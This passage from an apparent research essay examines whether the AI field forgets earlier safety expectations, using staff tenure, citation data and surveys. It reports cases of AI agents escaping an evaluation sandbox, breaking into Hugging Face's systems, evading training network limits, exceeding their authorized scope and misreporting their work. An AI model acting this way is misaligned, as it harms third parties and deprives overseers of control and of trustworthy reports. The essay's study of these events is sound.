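The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was much closer to that. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated both played important parts.

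The recorded response was also larger. OpenAI worked to isolate its testing environments more thoroughly and reviewed its models' activity. It also informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In July, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an article posted by his office that Congress needed to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies.

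OpenAI also paused some of its work in August, but it is unclear how much of this to count. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and was therefore pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) linked a further pause on August 18 to the same model. OpenAI may well have been more cautious about Astra because of the break-in, but these reports do not establish that.

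Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not initially join the response. Axios reported that, days before the August 18 announcement, the company had insisted its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down.

The documents show that before 2023 at least some people expected little response, that Bing led to little more than product changes, and that the Hugging Face break-in led to considerably more. They don't show that the field as a whole expected a strong response and later forgot. A veteran who says "we always knew nobody would react" may be correctly remembering her view from 2022. To check, an investigator would need something she wrote at the time, because other people's essays can't show what she believed.

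### OpenAI's decisions to hold back a model

A fair test also needs cases where caution did not fall, because the first two items alone could lead an investigator to assume that everyone used to be more careful.

Suppose a questionnaire has ten items, and caution fell in all of them. A veteran who remembers nothing specific, but feels that AI companies used to be more responsible, will score ten. A veteran with personal amnesia, who thinks things were always like this, will score zero. If caution fell in only five items and stayed the same in the other five, both will score five, and only someone who remembers the details will do much better. Papworth and colleagues included both rising and falling bird species in Yorkshire for much the same reason.

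OpenAI's release decisions are a plausible example. *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, published on February 14, 2019, announced GPT-2, a model that could write unusually fluent text, but OpenAI released only a small version at first. It gradually released larger versions and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorized scope or telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission. It had become less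 likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI held back | The full model, while releasing smaller versions | The whole release |
| Main worry | People using it for fake news, impersonation and spam | The model exceeding its authority and misreporting its work |
| What happened next | OpenAI released the full model after nearly nine months | OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, after nearly two months |

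The last entry in the table comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

In both years, OpenAI chose not to fully release a model it could have released, and gave safety as a reason. By that narrow measure, its caution did not fall, but the result differs by other measures. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, also had a staged release, beginning on September 3. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited it to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, all paying ChatGPT subscribers on its main plans would get access over the following days. That is much faster than GPT-2's staged release, which took nine months.

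On the other hand, OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities for longer. It was the first model OpenAI designated as having "critical" cyber capabilities, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features. A survey question about whether OpenAI "used to be more careful with releases" would therefore have no clear correct answer. Survey writers need to specify whether they mean release speed, restrictions on particular features or the decision to hold back a model.

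An investigator could also confuse the GPT-6.1 decision with a separate pause in training that same month. On September 20, a different OpenAI model exploited a gap in its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

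ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on October 1. By then OpenAI had blocked the models' internet access and used teams of agents to look for ways out. It described these changes on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In November, Bloomberg wrote in its coverage of GPT-6.2 Astra that training had "only recently resumed", although it had been running for more than six weeks. A later reader with only that article could easily think the pause lasted well into the autumn.

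The documents prove what OpenAI did and what reasons it gave, but not that it was equally worried in both years or that safety was its only motive. Some critics in 2019 thought OpenAI was exaggerating GPT-2's dangers for publicity. In 2026, a model that ignored instructions and misreported its work would also have been a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The risks were different too, and a company can become more careful about one and less careful about the other.

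One unchanged item is not enough, because respondents could get it right by guessing. Anthropic's policies provide a candidate for a second. In 2023, Anthropic promised stricter protections for ASL-3 models. It activated them in 2025, and in version 3.0 of its policy it committed to maintaining protections at least as strong against chemical and biological weapons. The question works best if it asks about protection against misuse by the model's users. A question about ASL-3 security in general would again be ambiguous, because in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed that security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

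## What researchers who arrived after 2022 inherit

Most people working on AI safety today probably joined after 2022, so they know what the field expected before then only if they have read about it or somebody told them. They are fairly easy to count, but no known study has asked them what they know about those expectations. The available evidence covers related questions, such as the age of the papers AI researchers cite and whether these researchers recognise older safety concepts.

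### The size of the influx

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Technical research grew from 300 to 600 people, while policy, governance and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500.

These totals limit how many of the 2025 group can have been there in 2022. If nobody had left, the share would be 36% overall, 50% in technical research and 20% in non-technical work. These figures are calculated from the totals rather than measured by McAleese, and every departure lowers them.

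But the 36% limit rests on rough estimates. McAleese listed the organizations he could find, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the size of each. A commenter on the post noticed that his new figures for past years were higher than his old ones, and thought he might still be undercounting by 50–100%. McAleese replied that he had added organizations and switched to a simpler method, which assumes that each organization always had its current size. The 36% is a maximum only if the 2022 and 2025 counts missed similar shares of people. If the 2022 count missed a third of people and the 2025 count missed nobody, the maximum would be 55%.

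Adding up McAleese's table also shows that 243 of the 604 technical staff, or 40%, work at organizations founded in 2023 or later. Some of them are veterans, and METR, one of the largest of these organizations, grew out of an older one. But most of the new organizations have no files of their own from before 2023, so a new employee has to look elsewhere to learn what people thought in 2021.

There are many newcomers outside safety research too. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2024), by Movva and colleagues, examined nearly 17,000 papers and found that half of all first authors in 2023 were new to language model research. They came from other parts of computer science, so many may have worked in AI for years before writing about language models. Someone who moved from computer vision in 2023, for example, may remember the AI research of 2019 well.

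Later figures also support this, although they count different things. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) reports that the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, published about 975 papers in 2015 and over 8,700 in 2025. The paper does not say what share of the authors were new, but its data allow a rough estimate. Of the 320,775 authors it identified at the leading NLP, machine learning and general AI venues between 2010 and 2026, only 50,552 had published there between 2015 and 2020. The other 84% include some who stopped before 2015, but far fewer people published in those years, so most of the 84% probably appeared after 2020.

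However, Jurgens found that 4,181 (77%) of the 5,403 researchers who mainly published on NLP between 2015 and 2020 published at least one more paper on it after 2020. One paper in about six years is a low bar, and some of these researchers may now have little to do with the field. But the figure suggests that newcomers could still find plenty of veterans to ask.

### The age of the papers researchers cite

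If newcomers learn the field's past by reading, the age of the papers that AI researchers cite might show how far back their reading goes. Several studies have found that references became much more recent in the 2010s, and some call this "citation amnesia".

Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) analysed about 71,500 NLP papers in *Forgotten Knowledge*. The share of references to work at least ten years old rose from 1990 to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021, a historical low that erased all the gains since 1990. They also found that the most cited papers since 2000 tended to cite work from a narrower range of years, and they worry that young researchers copy the habit. They mention anecdotes of beginners who call anything more than two or three years old an "old paper", but do not say how common this is.

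*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compares about 300,000 papers from 15 fields, posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022. The table below gives the mean age of references, in years, for the four AI fields and one branch of physics.

| Field | 2013 | 2014 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
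| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Average of the four AI fields | 12.2 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| High-energy physics (phenomenology) | 10.3 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 13.7 |

The average for AI nearly halved, but just over a third of the fall came in the first year, mostly from the general AI category. The number of papers in that category also halved between 2013 and 2014, so the kind of paper people posted there may have changed. Without that category, the average still fell from 10.4 to 6.6 years.

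The fall had also nearly stopped by 2020, so people who arrived after 2022 cannot have caused it. If AI researchers neglect older work, the newcomers picked up the habit from their seniors.

Nguyen and Eger think AI papers cite newer work because the field produces knowledge so quickly that older papers become outdated sooner, and because a growing field has more recent papers to cite. They don't see this as neglect. They note that submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022. The comparison between fields supports their explanation, since references became older in high-energy physics, where the number of papers hardly grew.

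However, if authors' preference for recent work stays the same, the mean age of their references falls only when the field's growth speeds up. If the field grows by the same percentage every year, the mean age stays constant, however large the field becomes. In the simplest case, where authors cite all earlier papers equally often and output grows at a continuous rate *g*, the mean age is 1/*g*, or about 13 years for a field that grows by 8% a year and 5.5 years for one that grows by 20%.

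Growth in NLP did speed up, so we can estimate its effect. The number of authors at the main NLP venues grew by about 8% a year between 1980 and 2022, and conference submissions grew by about 20% a year from 2013 to 2022. If we assume that the field's output grew by 8% a year until 2013 and 20% afterwards, and that authors kept their 2013 preference for recent work, the mean age of cited work would have fallen from 10.9 years to about 8.3. It actually fell to 6.2, so faster growth would explain a little over half of the change.

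This estimate is rough and depends heavily on the growth rate. The number of NLP papers on arXiv rose 32-fold over the same period, and at that rate, growth would explain more than the entire fall. But part of that increase came from researchers who had always written papers and began posting them there, so the true figure is probably between these two estimates.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, tried to test the same explanation, growth in the number of papers, with a sample from about 240 million papers that ran to 2023. They report a 12.8% fall for NLP from its peak around 2015 and a 5.5% fall for machine learning, but they describe this in one place as a fall in the age of references and in another as a fall in the share over ten years old. When they adjusted for growth by dividing the mean age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, the fall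 for NLP was 10.4%. They conclude that growth is not the main cause.

This adjustment does not work as a test. When a field publishes more papers, the logarithm rises, so dividing by it makes the fall in citation age look larger. A valid adjustment should reduce the apparent fall, showing how much remains after accounting for the larger number of recent papers. It is also unclear how the adjusted fall could be smaller than the original, unless the number of NLP papers in the sample went down.

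Wahle and colleagues found that the share of older references has also fallen in the humanities since about 2015 and in the social sciences since about 2018. This result is more of a problem for Nguyen and Eger, because a sudden burst of technical progress seems an unlikely reason in those fields. Wahle and colleagues call the cause uncertain and suggest that preprints, pressure to publish and reviewers' preferences may all contribute.

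Growth probably explains much of the change in AI, but perhaps not all of it. Even if it explained all of it, that would not show that newcomers know the older work. If papers from 2015 are now a small part of a huge literature, a student can easily miss them even if no one has neglected them.

Citations are a poor guide to what people know about earlier expectations of AI misbehavior. A researcher who has read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has no reason to cite it in a paper about translation. Much of the early discussion also took place on forums such as LessWrong, which NLP papers rarely cite. These studies show that the field's attention has shifted to more recent work, but they show hardly anything about what its members think used to be normal.

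### What senior and junior researchers remember

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. They asked each person to compare the field at the start of their career with the field at the time of the interview. The academics among them were split almost evenly between early, middle and late career.

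The oldest participants described a field that few of their younger colleagues can have known. Senior and emeritus professors agreed that it was once a small community where everybody knew each other. The American defence research agency DARPA funded them without asking for specific results, and they judged a new system by whether it did something no machine had done before. Benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores, became dominant only in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

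Some participants also thought that losing this experience mattered. A senior researcher in industry complained that most reviewers were now junior people who "have not seen the effort" behind earlier papers. If so, newcomers also help decide which work the field values.

But not every view followed seniority. Early-career and late-career professors both complained that the field rewarded benchmark results above everything else. Mid-career researchers disliked Python the most, possibly because they had chosen other programming languages before nearly everyone in the field adopted it, but the interviews do not settle this. Younger and older researchers mostly had no strong opinion of Python.

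This looks like generational amnesia but meets only some of the conditions Papworth and colleagues set. Older researchers remember a change, and Gururaja and colleagues used publication records to confirm some of what these researchers described, such as the growing number of authors and increasing reliance on a few software tools. But these records cannot show whether people trusted each other more in 1985. Professors who all remember a friendlier field could be right, or they could share a memory illusion.

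The interviews also provide very little evidence about newcomers, because Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three papers at relevant venues, which excluded most recent arrivals. Showing that newcomers lack the older picture would require asking them.

### Whether AI researchers know older safety concepts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers about older ideas, but not about their history. He surveyed 111 people, of whom about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four safety concepts and four concepts from ordinary machine learning.

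One earlier safety concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Bostrom discussed it at length in 2014. It is directly relevant to what people once expected to go wrong, because it implies that a system might resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
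|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue human values) | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

Twenty-one percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and others had heard of it or knew a little about it. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

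These figures also look less striking next to those for machine learning concepts, because many AI researchers don't know the parts of their own subject that they don't use. More than 40% of respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, Markov random fields and empirical risk minimization, both of which appear in university courses on machine learning.

The survey doesn't show that newcomers know less than veterans, because Field asked about years of experience but did not compare familiarity across experience levels. The median academic had about five years of professional experience, which suggests that many respondents had started working in AI before the end of 2022. If they did not know what instrumental convergence was, the concept may never have been common knowledge among AI researchers, in which case their unfamiliarity is not evidence that the wider field forgot it.

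The sample may also be unusual, since only about 10% of those invited took part and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, in which case the true level of familiarity is even lower.

But 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. At least some must have reached this view without knowing the term for it. A researcher can pick up an old idea from a colleague or a recent experiment and never learn that others wrote about it in 2014. A questionnaire for newcomers should therefore describe the expectation in plain words and ask separately whether they know that people held it before 2022.

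### What training passes on

Recent changes in NLP teaching may have widened some of these gaps, even though training is the most obvious way to close them. Participants told Gururaja and colleagues that new students once needed about six months to get started but now need a few weeks, because they can rely on shared software for much of the work. Some participants now teach people with no computer science background to build applications by writing instructions for a language model. One used to make students build methods from scratch so they understood the details, but had given up because modern methods were too complicated.

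This is a sensible way to train people who need to produce results quickly. It also lets newcomers do useful work without learning why earlier researchers built things differently, or what went wrong when they did.

Courses in AI safety have good reason to assign old texts, since some of the field's central arguments are more than ten years old. In 2022, the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which introduced many newcomers to the subject, included an extract from *Superintelligence* on instrumental convergence and Christiano's *What failure looks like*. No known study has tracked how much early material remains in the current reading lists of such courses.

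The comparison would take little work, because course organisers often publish their reading lists with dates. In the readings from before 2022, an investigator should record expectations about what advanced AI might do separately from expectations about how governments or companies would react to an accident. A course could assign three chapters of Bostrom on the first and nothing on the second. Its students would then know the old arguments about misbehavior but not whether anyone in 2021 expected an AI company to pause. The investigator should also check whether the course treats an old text as a record of what people thought or only as an explanation of a concept.

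### Bridge failures and the replacement of engineers

Civil engineering has a well-known story about a profession failing to pass on its experience. In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Sibly and Walker observed that major bridge failures seemed to occur about every 30 years. The engineer and historian Henry Petroski later popularized the idea. On this account, the engineers who develop a new type of bridge understand its weaknesses and design cautiously. Their successors know mainly that such bridges have stood up well, so they make them longer or lighter until one collapses.

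The pattern rests on just five failures, and therefore four intervals:

| Bridge | Year | Years since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | – |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | 30 |

The regular intervals are suspicious, because so many bridges have collapsed that it is not hard to find five collapses about 30 years apart. Other major collapses do not fit the cycle. A railway bridge at Münchenstein in Switzerland fell in 1891 and killed more than 70 people, and Vancouver's Second Narrows Bridge collapsed during construction in 1958.

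Petroski projected the next failure for around 2000. London's Millennium Bridge swayed alarmingly when it opened that June but did not collapse, so it supports the theory only if failure is defined broadly enough to include swaying.

The explanation may still be right in some cases, and Tacoma Narrows is the best example. Wind had destroyed or damaged several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and engineers of the 1930s could have read about them. They built a very light and flexible bridge anyway, and a moderate wind brought it down four months after it opened. This suggests that an available record may do little good if nobody thinks it is relevant.

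The cycle itself is no guide to timing in AI, where most veterans have not retired and newcomers can outnumber them within a few years.

### Why newcomers may have an advantage

Arguably, none of this matters very much, because newcomers can read about what they did not live through. Better access to old work seems to have helped in the past. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Verstak and colleagues, who found that 28% of references in computer science papers from 2013 were over ten years old. That share had risen by 39% since 1990, which the study credited to the internet and academic search engines. The bird reserve staff whom Jones interviewed may also have used records, since the less experienced ones gave much the same estimates as their senior colleagues.

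Someone who reads the documents may even know more than someone who was there. Karnofsky had worked on AI safety policies since 2023, yet he described the original version of Anthropic's policy incorrectly. A newcomer who spent half an hour reading that version would not have made the same mistake.

But newcomers have to know that there is something to look up. A person who has never heard that Anthropic once promised to pause will not search for the promise, and the latest version of the policy will look normal to her. Reading may also influence people less than one would hope. Field gave his respondents short texts, most of them about the dangers of advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. His experiment measured agreement rather than knowledge, though, and newcomers can learn what people expected in 2021 without agreeing with them.

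Newcomers may notice things that veterans have stopped noticing. Veterans have watched AI systems misbehave in gradually more serious ways, and each incident may have seemed only slightly worse than the one before. An engineer who came from aviation in 2026 would lack the field's earlier baseline, but she would compare the response to the Hugging Face break-in with how airlines and regulators respond to a crash, and might find it shockingly weak.

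The votes on Chatbot Arena give this idea some support, because people who started voting later judged the same pairs of models more harshly. But this is probably because they had seen better models elsewhere, so their standards came from the conditions they first met, as in generational amnesia. Those conditions happened to make them more demanding about the quality of answers. The same effect could easily make newcomers more tolerant of misbehavior. A student who first used AI after the summer of 2026 may think it a normal part of AI development that models occasionally break into other companies' systems.

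A newcomer's background may matter as much as the date of arrival. Investigators who compare entry cohorts should also ask what people did before they joined, and analyse those from industries with strict safety rules separately from those straight out of university. Otherwise the two groups' differences from the veterans could cancel out, and the average newcomer would appear to have the same baseline as the veterans.

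## What a developer loses as it grows and staff leave

Newcomers can ask colleagues about the past only if some of those colleagues were there. At the fastest-growing AI developers very few were, mainly because these companies have hired so many people since, and partly because others have left. It is harder to say what a company loses when somebody leaves. Economists' estimates of how quickly shipyards, aircraft makers and ambulance companies lose production skill differ enormously. Little is known about whether organizations lose their sense of danger at a similar rate.

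### How many of today's staff were there

Suppose a company had *N* researchers when some event took place. If each year its headcount grows by a factor of *g* and it keeps a fraction *r* of its existing staff, then after *t* years it will have *N* × *g*ᵗ researchers, of whom *N* × *r*ᵗ were there for the event. The share of current researchers who were there is therefore (*r*/*g*)ᵗ. If headcount doubles every year and the company keeps 80% of its staff, the share is 40% after one year and 16% after two. The calculation doesn't require the original headcount, which companies seldom publish.

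Since 2022, the number of people in research and advanced engineering roles has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in these roles at ten companies.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of recruits were still at each company after two years. If people keep leaving at the same rate, squaring that share gives the proportion who stay for four years.

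| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | 97% | 152% | 27% |
| Share who were there four years ago, if nobody left | 6.6% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Recruits who stay for two years | 67% | 80% | 78% |
| Share who were there four years ago, with departures at that rate | 3.0% | 1.6% | 23% |
| Equivalent to | 1 in 34 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 4 |

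At OpenAI and Anthropic, growth reduces the share of early staff far more than departures do. For every 100 researchers OpenAI had at the start, about 45 would still be there, but they would now be among 1,500. The company would still have what those 45 people know, but a newcomer would be very unlikely to sit next to one of them.

The two sources are not exactly comparable. SignalFire counted all employees, including sales staff and recruiters, while Zeki left out managers, executives and all non-technical staff. SignalFire's figures also cover 2023 and 2024 and describe only people's first two years in the job. Someone who had already spent five years at OpenAI by 2022 may have been more settled, or may have had shares valuable enough to let them leave whenever they liked.

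Zeki's data allow a rough check, because a company's growth is its hires minus its departures. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people in these roles for each one who left, a net gain of 4.7 per departure. If it grew by 97% that year, about 21% of its starting staff must have left, so it kept 79%, compared with 82% a year based on SignalFire's figure. Anthropic hired 22 people per departure, and the same calculation gives 93%, compared with SignalFire's 89%. Using these rates would change the four-year shares only slightly, to 2.6% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic.

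The share of DeepMind's staff who were there four years ago is much less certain, because DeepMind has grown slowly enough for departures to affect it a lot. It hired about 12 people per departure in the second quarter of 2023 but about two in the third quarter of 2026. At 27% growth, those ratios imply yearly retention of 98% and 73%, so the share could be anything from 11% to 35%. Google also merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023. If Zeki counted the Brain researchers as new hires, it overstated how many newcomers DeepMind had, since many of those researchers had worked on AI at Google for years.

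The shares also depend on the starting date. Counting from the end of 2022 to August 2026 raises them to about 4% at OpenAI, 2% at Anthropic and 26% at DeepMind.

An investigator can apply the formula to any dated event. Anthropic published its pledge to pause in September 2023 and dropped the pledge's general form in February 2026. On these figures, about 8% of its research and engineering staff in February 2026 had been there when it made the pledge. The other 92% or so joined later, so they could not have forgotten seeing it made from inside the company, although some will have read about it at the time.

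This assumes that growth was steady and treats all staff alike. The people who remain from 2022 include the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the others may well hold senior positions too. Newcomers are more likely to hear these people's views than an average colleague's. Whether that makes what newcomers learn more or less accurate depends on how well these people remember.

### An insider's account of tenure at OpenAI

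One former employee's experience fits the formula quite well. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen (2025) writes that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and over 3,000 a year later, when he was in the top 30% by tenure. If the headcount had exactly tripled and nobody had left, 33% of staff would have been there at least as long as he had. Using SignalFire's retention rate for OpenAI lowers the figure to 27%.

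This checks the arithmetic over a single year, so it gives little evidence of whether growth and retention stay constant over four. It also covers the whole company rather than just its research staff. Zeki's average growth rate for research staff would have put French-Owen in the top 42%, so OpenAI as a whole seems to have grown faster that year than its research side usually does. That would not be surprising, since SignalFire (2026) found that developers have built up sales, marketing and support departments much like those of large technology companies, and that recruiting and human resources alone make up 9.2% of staff at six leading developers.

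The company has kept growing since. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relays a report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. If it succeeds, at least 44% of its staff at the end of the year will have joined since March.

French-Owen also thought that the longer people had worked at OpenAI, the more likely they were to see it as a research lab or a non-profit working for the public good. A former DeepMind engineer similarly told Nolan that people who joined before ChatGPT had expected to work in a research lab and then had to build products for Google.

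Generational amnesia would produce differences like these, but they may have a simpler cause. Someone who joined a small non-profit lab in 2019 probably wanted different things from someone who joined the maker of ChatGPT in 2024, so the two might have disagreed from the start, whatever they knew about the company's past. Both accounts also concern what the employer was for, and don't show what the different cohorts expected AI systems to do.

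### Why short tenure is not inexperience

Someone new to a company may have worked in the field for years. Of the people who left DeepMind's research and engineering roles in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, at least 60% went to other large AI developers: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The scientist John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. All three count as newcomers when Anthropic's staff tenure is calculated.

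Such moves don't reduce the total number of veterans across the companies. Zeki also estimated that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown 23% a year since 2022. If total headcount grew at that rate, up to 44% of these staff could have been at one of the companies four years earlier, compared with at most 7% for OpenAI alone. Even this figure excludes people who were at a university or a small company in 2022, some of whom know the early discussions better than anyone at the large developers.

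Staff who leave take mostly general knowledge with them. A researcher who leaves DeepMind can tell her new colleagues what people in the field expected in 2021, but she cannot bring DeepMind's internal documents, and confidentiality may stop her from explaining why a particular team made a particular decision. Her former colleagues have one fewer person to ask, and her new ones may have to wait before she can join them. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) mentions reports that DeepMind keeps some departing researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while it continues to pay them.

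Experienced recruits do not necessarily know the field's past. SignalFire's 2025 report lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe, a payments company, as the main sources of recruits for AI developers. French-Owen, who worked on business software before joining OpenAI, describes a steady flow of engineers there from Meta. An engineer who has run large computer systems for 15 years may have first thought about AI misbehavior in 2025. A survey of developer staff should therefore ask separately what year they joined their employer and what year they started working on AI.

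### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

Research on organizational forgetting, the loss of knowledge an organization has acquired, grew out of research on learning. Factories usually need fewer hours to make each unit as they gain experience. Economists used to assume that this experience lasted, so they measured it by a factory's total past output. The forgetting model instead multiplies an organization's stock of experience from the previous period by a parameter, λ, and adds whatever the organization has produced since. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and if it is well below 1, only recent production helps. Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best predicts the organization's productivity over time.

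In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) applied this model to American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its stock of knowledge gained in production from one month to the next. At that rate, only about 3% would survive a year without new production.

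Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates of forgetting than the earlier estimates, and thought the true rate might be zero. He used primary records in the National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. When a yard switches to a less familiar kind of ship, its output per worker drops, and an economist who does not know about the switch may conclude that the workers have forgotten something.

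The best-known aircraft study, the economist C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), has met a similar objection. It examines Lockheed's production of the L-1011, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, and when it increased output again, it needed more labour per aircraft than before. Benkard estimated that the company retained about 61% of its experience from one year to the next.

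Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski later argued that more ordinary problems explained much of this, as Clement (2011) recounts in *Is forgetting a problem?*. Two of them had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, and knew that parts ran short, workers went on strike, and airlines with grounded aircraft sometimes demanded parts from unfinished ones. When the researchers included these problems in a model of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, it closely matched actual costs without any organizational forgetting. For the L-1011, they had to use a proxy for parts shortages because they had no data from Lockheed, but forgetting again played a smaller role.

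They also looked at costs around strikes at both companies and found only small, brief increases. This is weaker evidence about staff turnover because supervisors and managers kept the production lines going, and the strikers came back afterwards, while researchers who leave for a rival usually don't.

So the annual loss in these two industries could be nearly everything, about 40% or almost nothing, depending on the study. None of these rates should be applied to an AI developer. But the disputes suggest that if a developer handles an incident worse than it handled a similar one three years earlier, investigators should consider whether it had less time, fewer spare staff or a harder problem before concluding that it forgot something.

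### Leaving and forgetting among ambulance crews

*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses records of ambulance journeys in Mississippi to separate what an organization loses when people leave from what the people who stay forget, which none of the studies above could do properly. It is the most useful study here because these two losses resemble the mechanisms behind generational and personal amnesia, respectively.

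The records covered about 613,000 journeys to injured patients between 1991 and 2005 and identified the paramedic on each one, so David and Brachet could work out how much experience each paramedic had and when each one left. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Ambulance companies send the nearest available crew, so the best paramedics do not systematically get the hardest cases.

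They first treated each company as a single unit, as earlier researchers had, and found that it kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, or about 25% over a year. They then estimated separate rates for paramedics who stayed, whose experience kept 77% of its value each quarter, and for those who had left, whose experience kept 37%. The 23 percentage points lost among those who stayed are skill decay, and the 40-point difference between the two groups is the effect of turnover. In the simplest version of the model, the turnover effect was only 19 points.

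David and Brachet attribute 62% of organizational forgetting to turnover and 38% to skill decay. These percentages describe what happens when a paramedic with no experience replaces one with average experience. They don't reflect how often that happens, so in a company that almost nobody leaves, skill decay would account for most of the loss.

The losses also sound worse than they were. The same study found that 50% more experience made a paramedic only about 40 seconds faster. At that rate, losing three-quarters of one's experience would add about two minutes to a 36-minute journey. That delay might matter to a badly injured patient, but the company would still get people to hospital. An organization can lose a lot of knowledge and still function, which may be partly why nobody notices.

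David and Brachet also point out that skill decay matters less where people don't stay long, because they have little time to forget. On the figures above, half of OpenAI's research staff have been there for less than ten months, and half of Anthropic's for less than eight. If staff at those companies don't know how things were there in 2022, it must mostly be because they hadn't joined yet. Personal amnesia is more plausible among the few who were there, and among people who spent those years elsewhere in the field.

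They also argue that failing to record experience can worsen both kinds of loss, because existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories with and new staff have no shared body of knowledge to draw on. The study did not compare companies with better and worse records, so it did not test this, but the argument is a sensible reason to expect good documents to help with either kind of amnesia.

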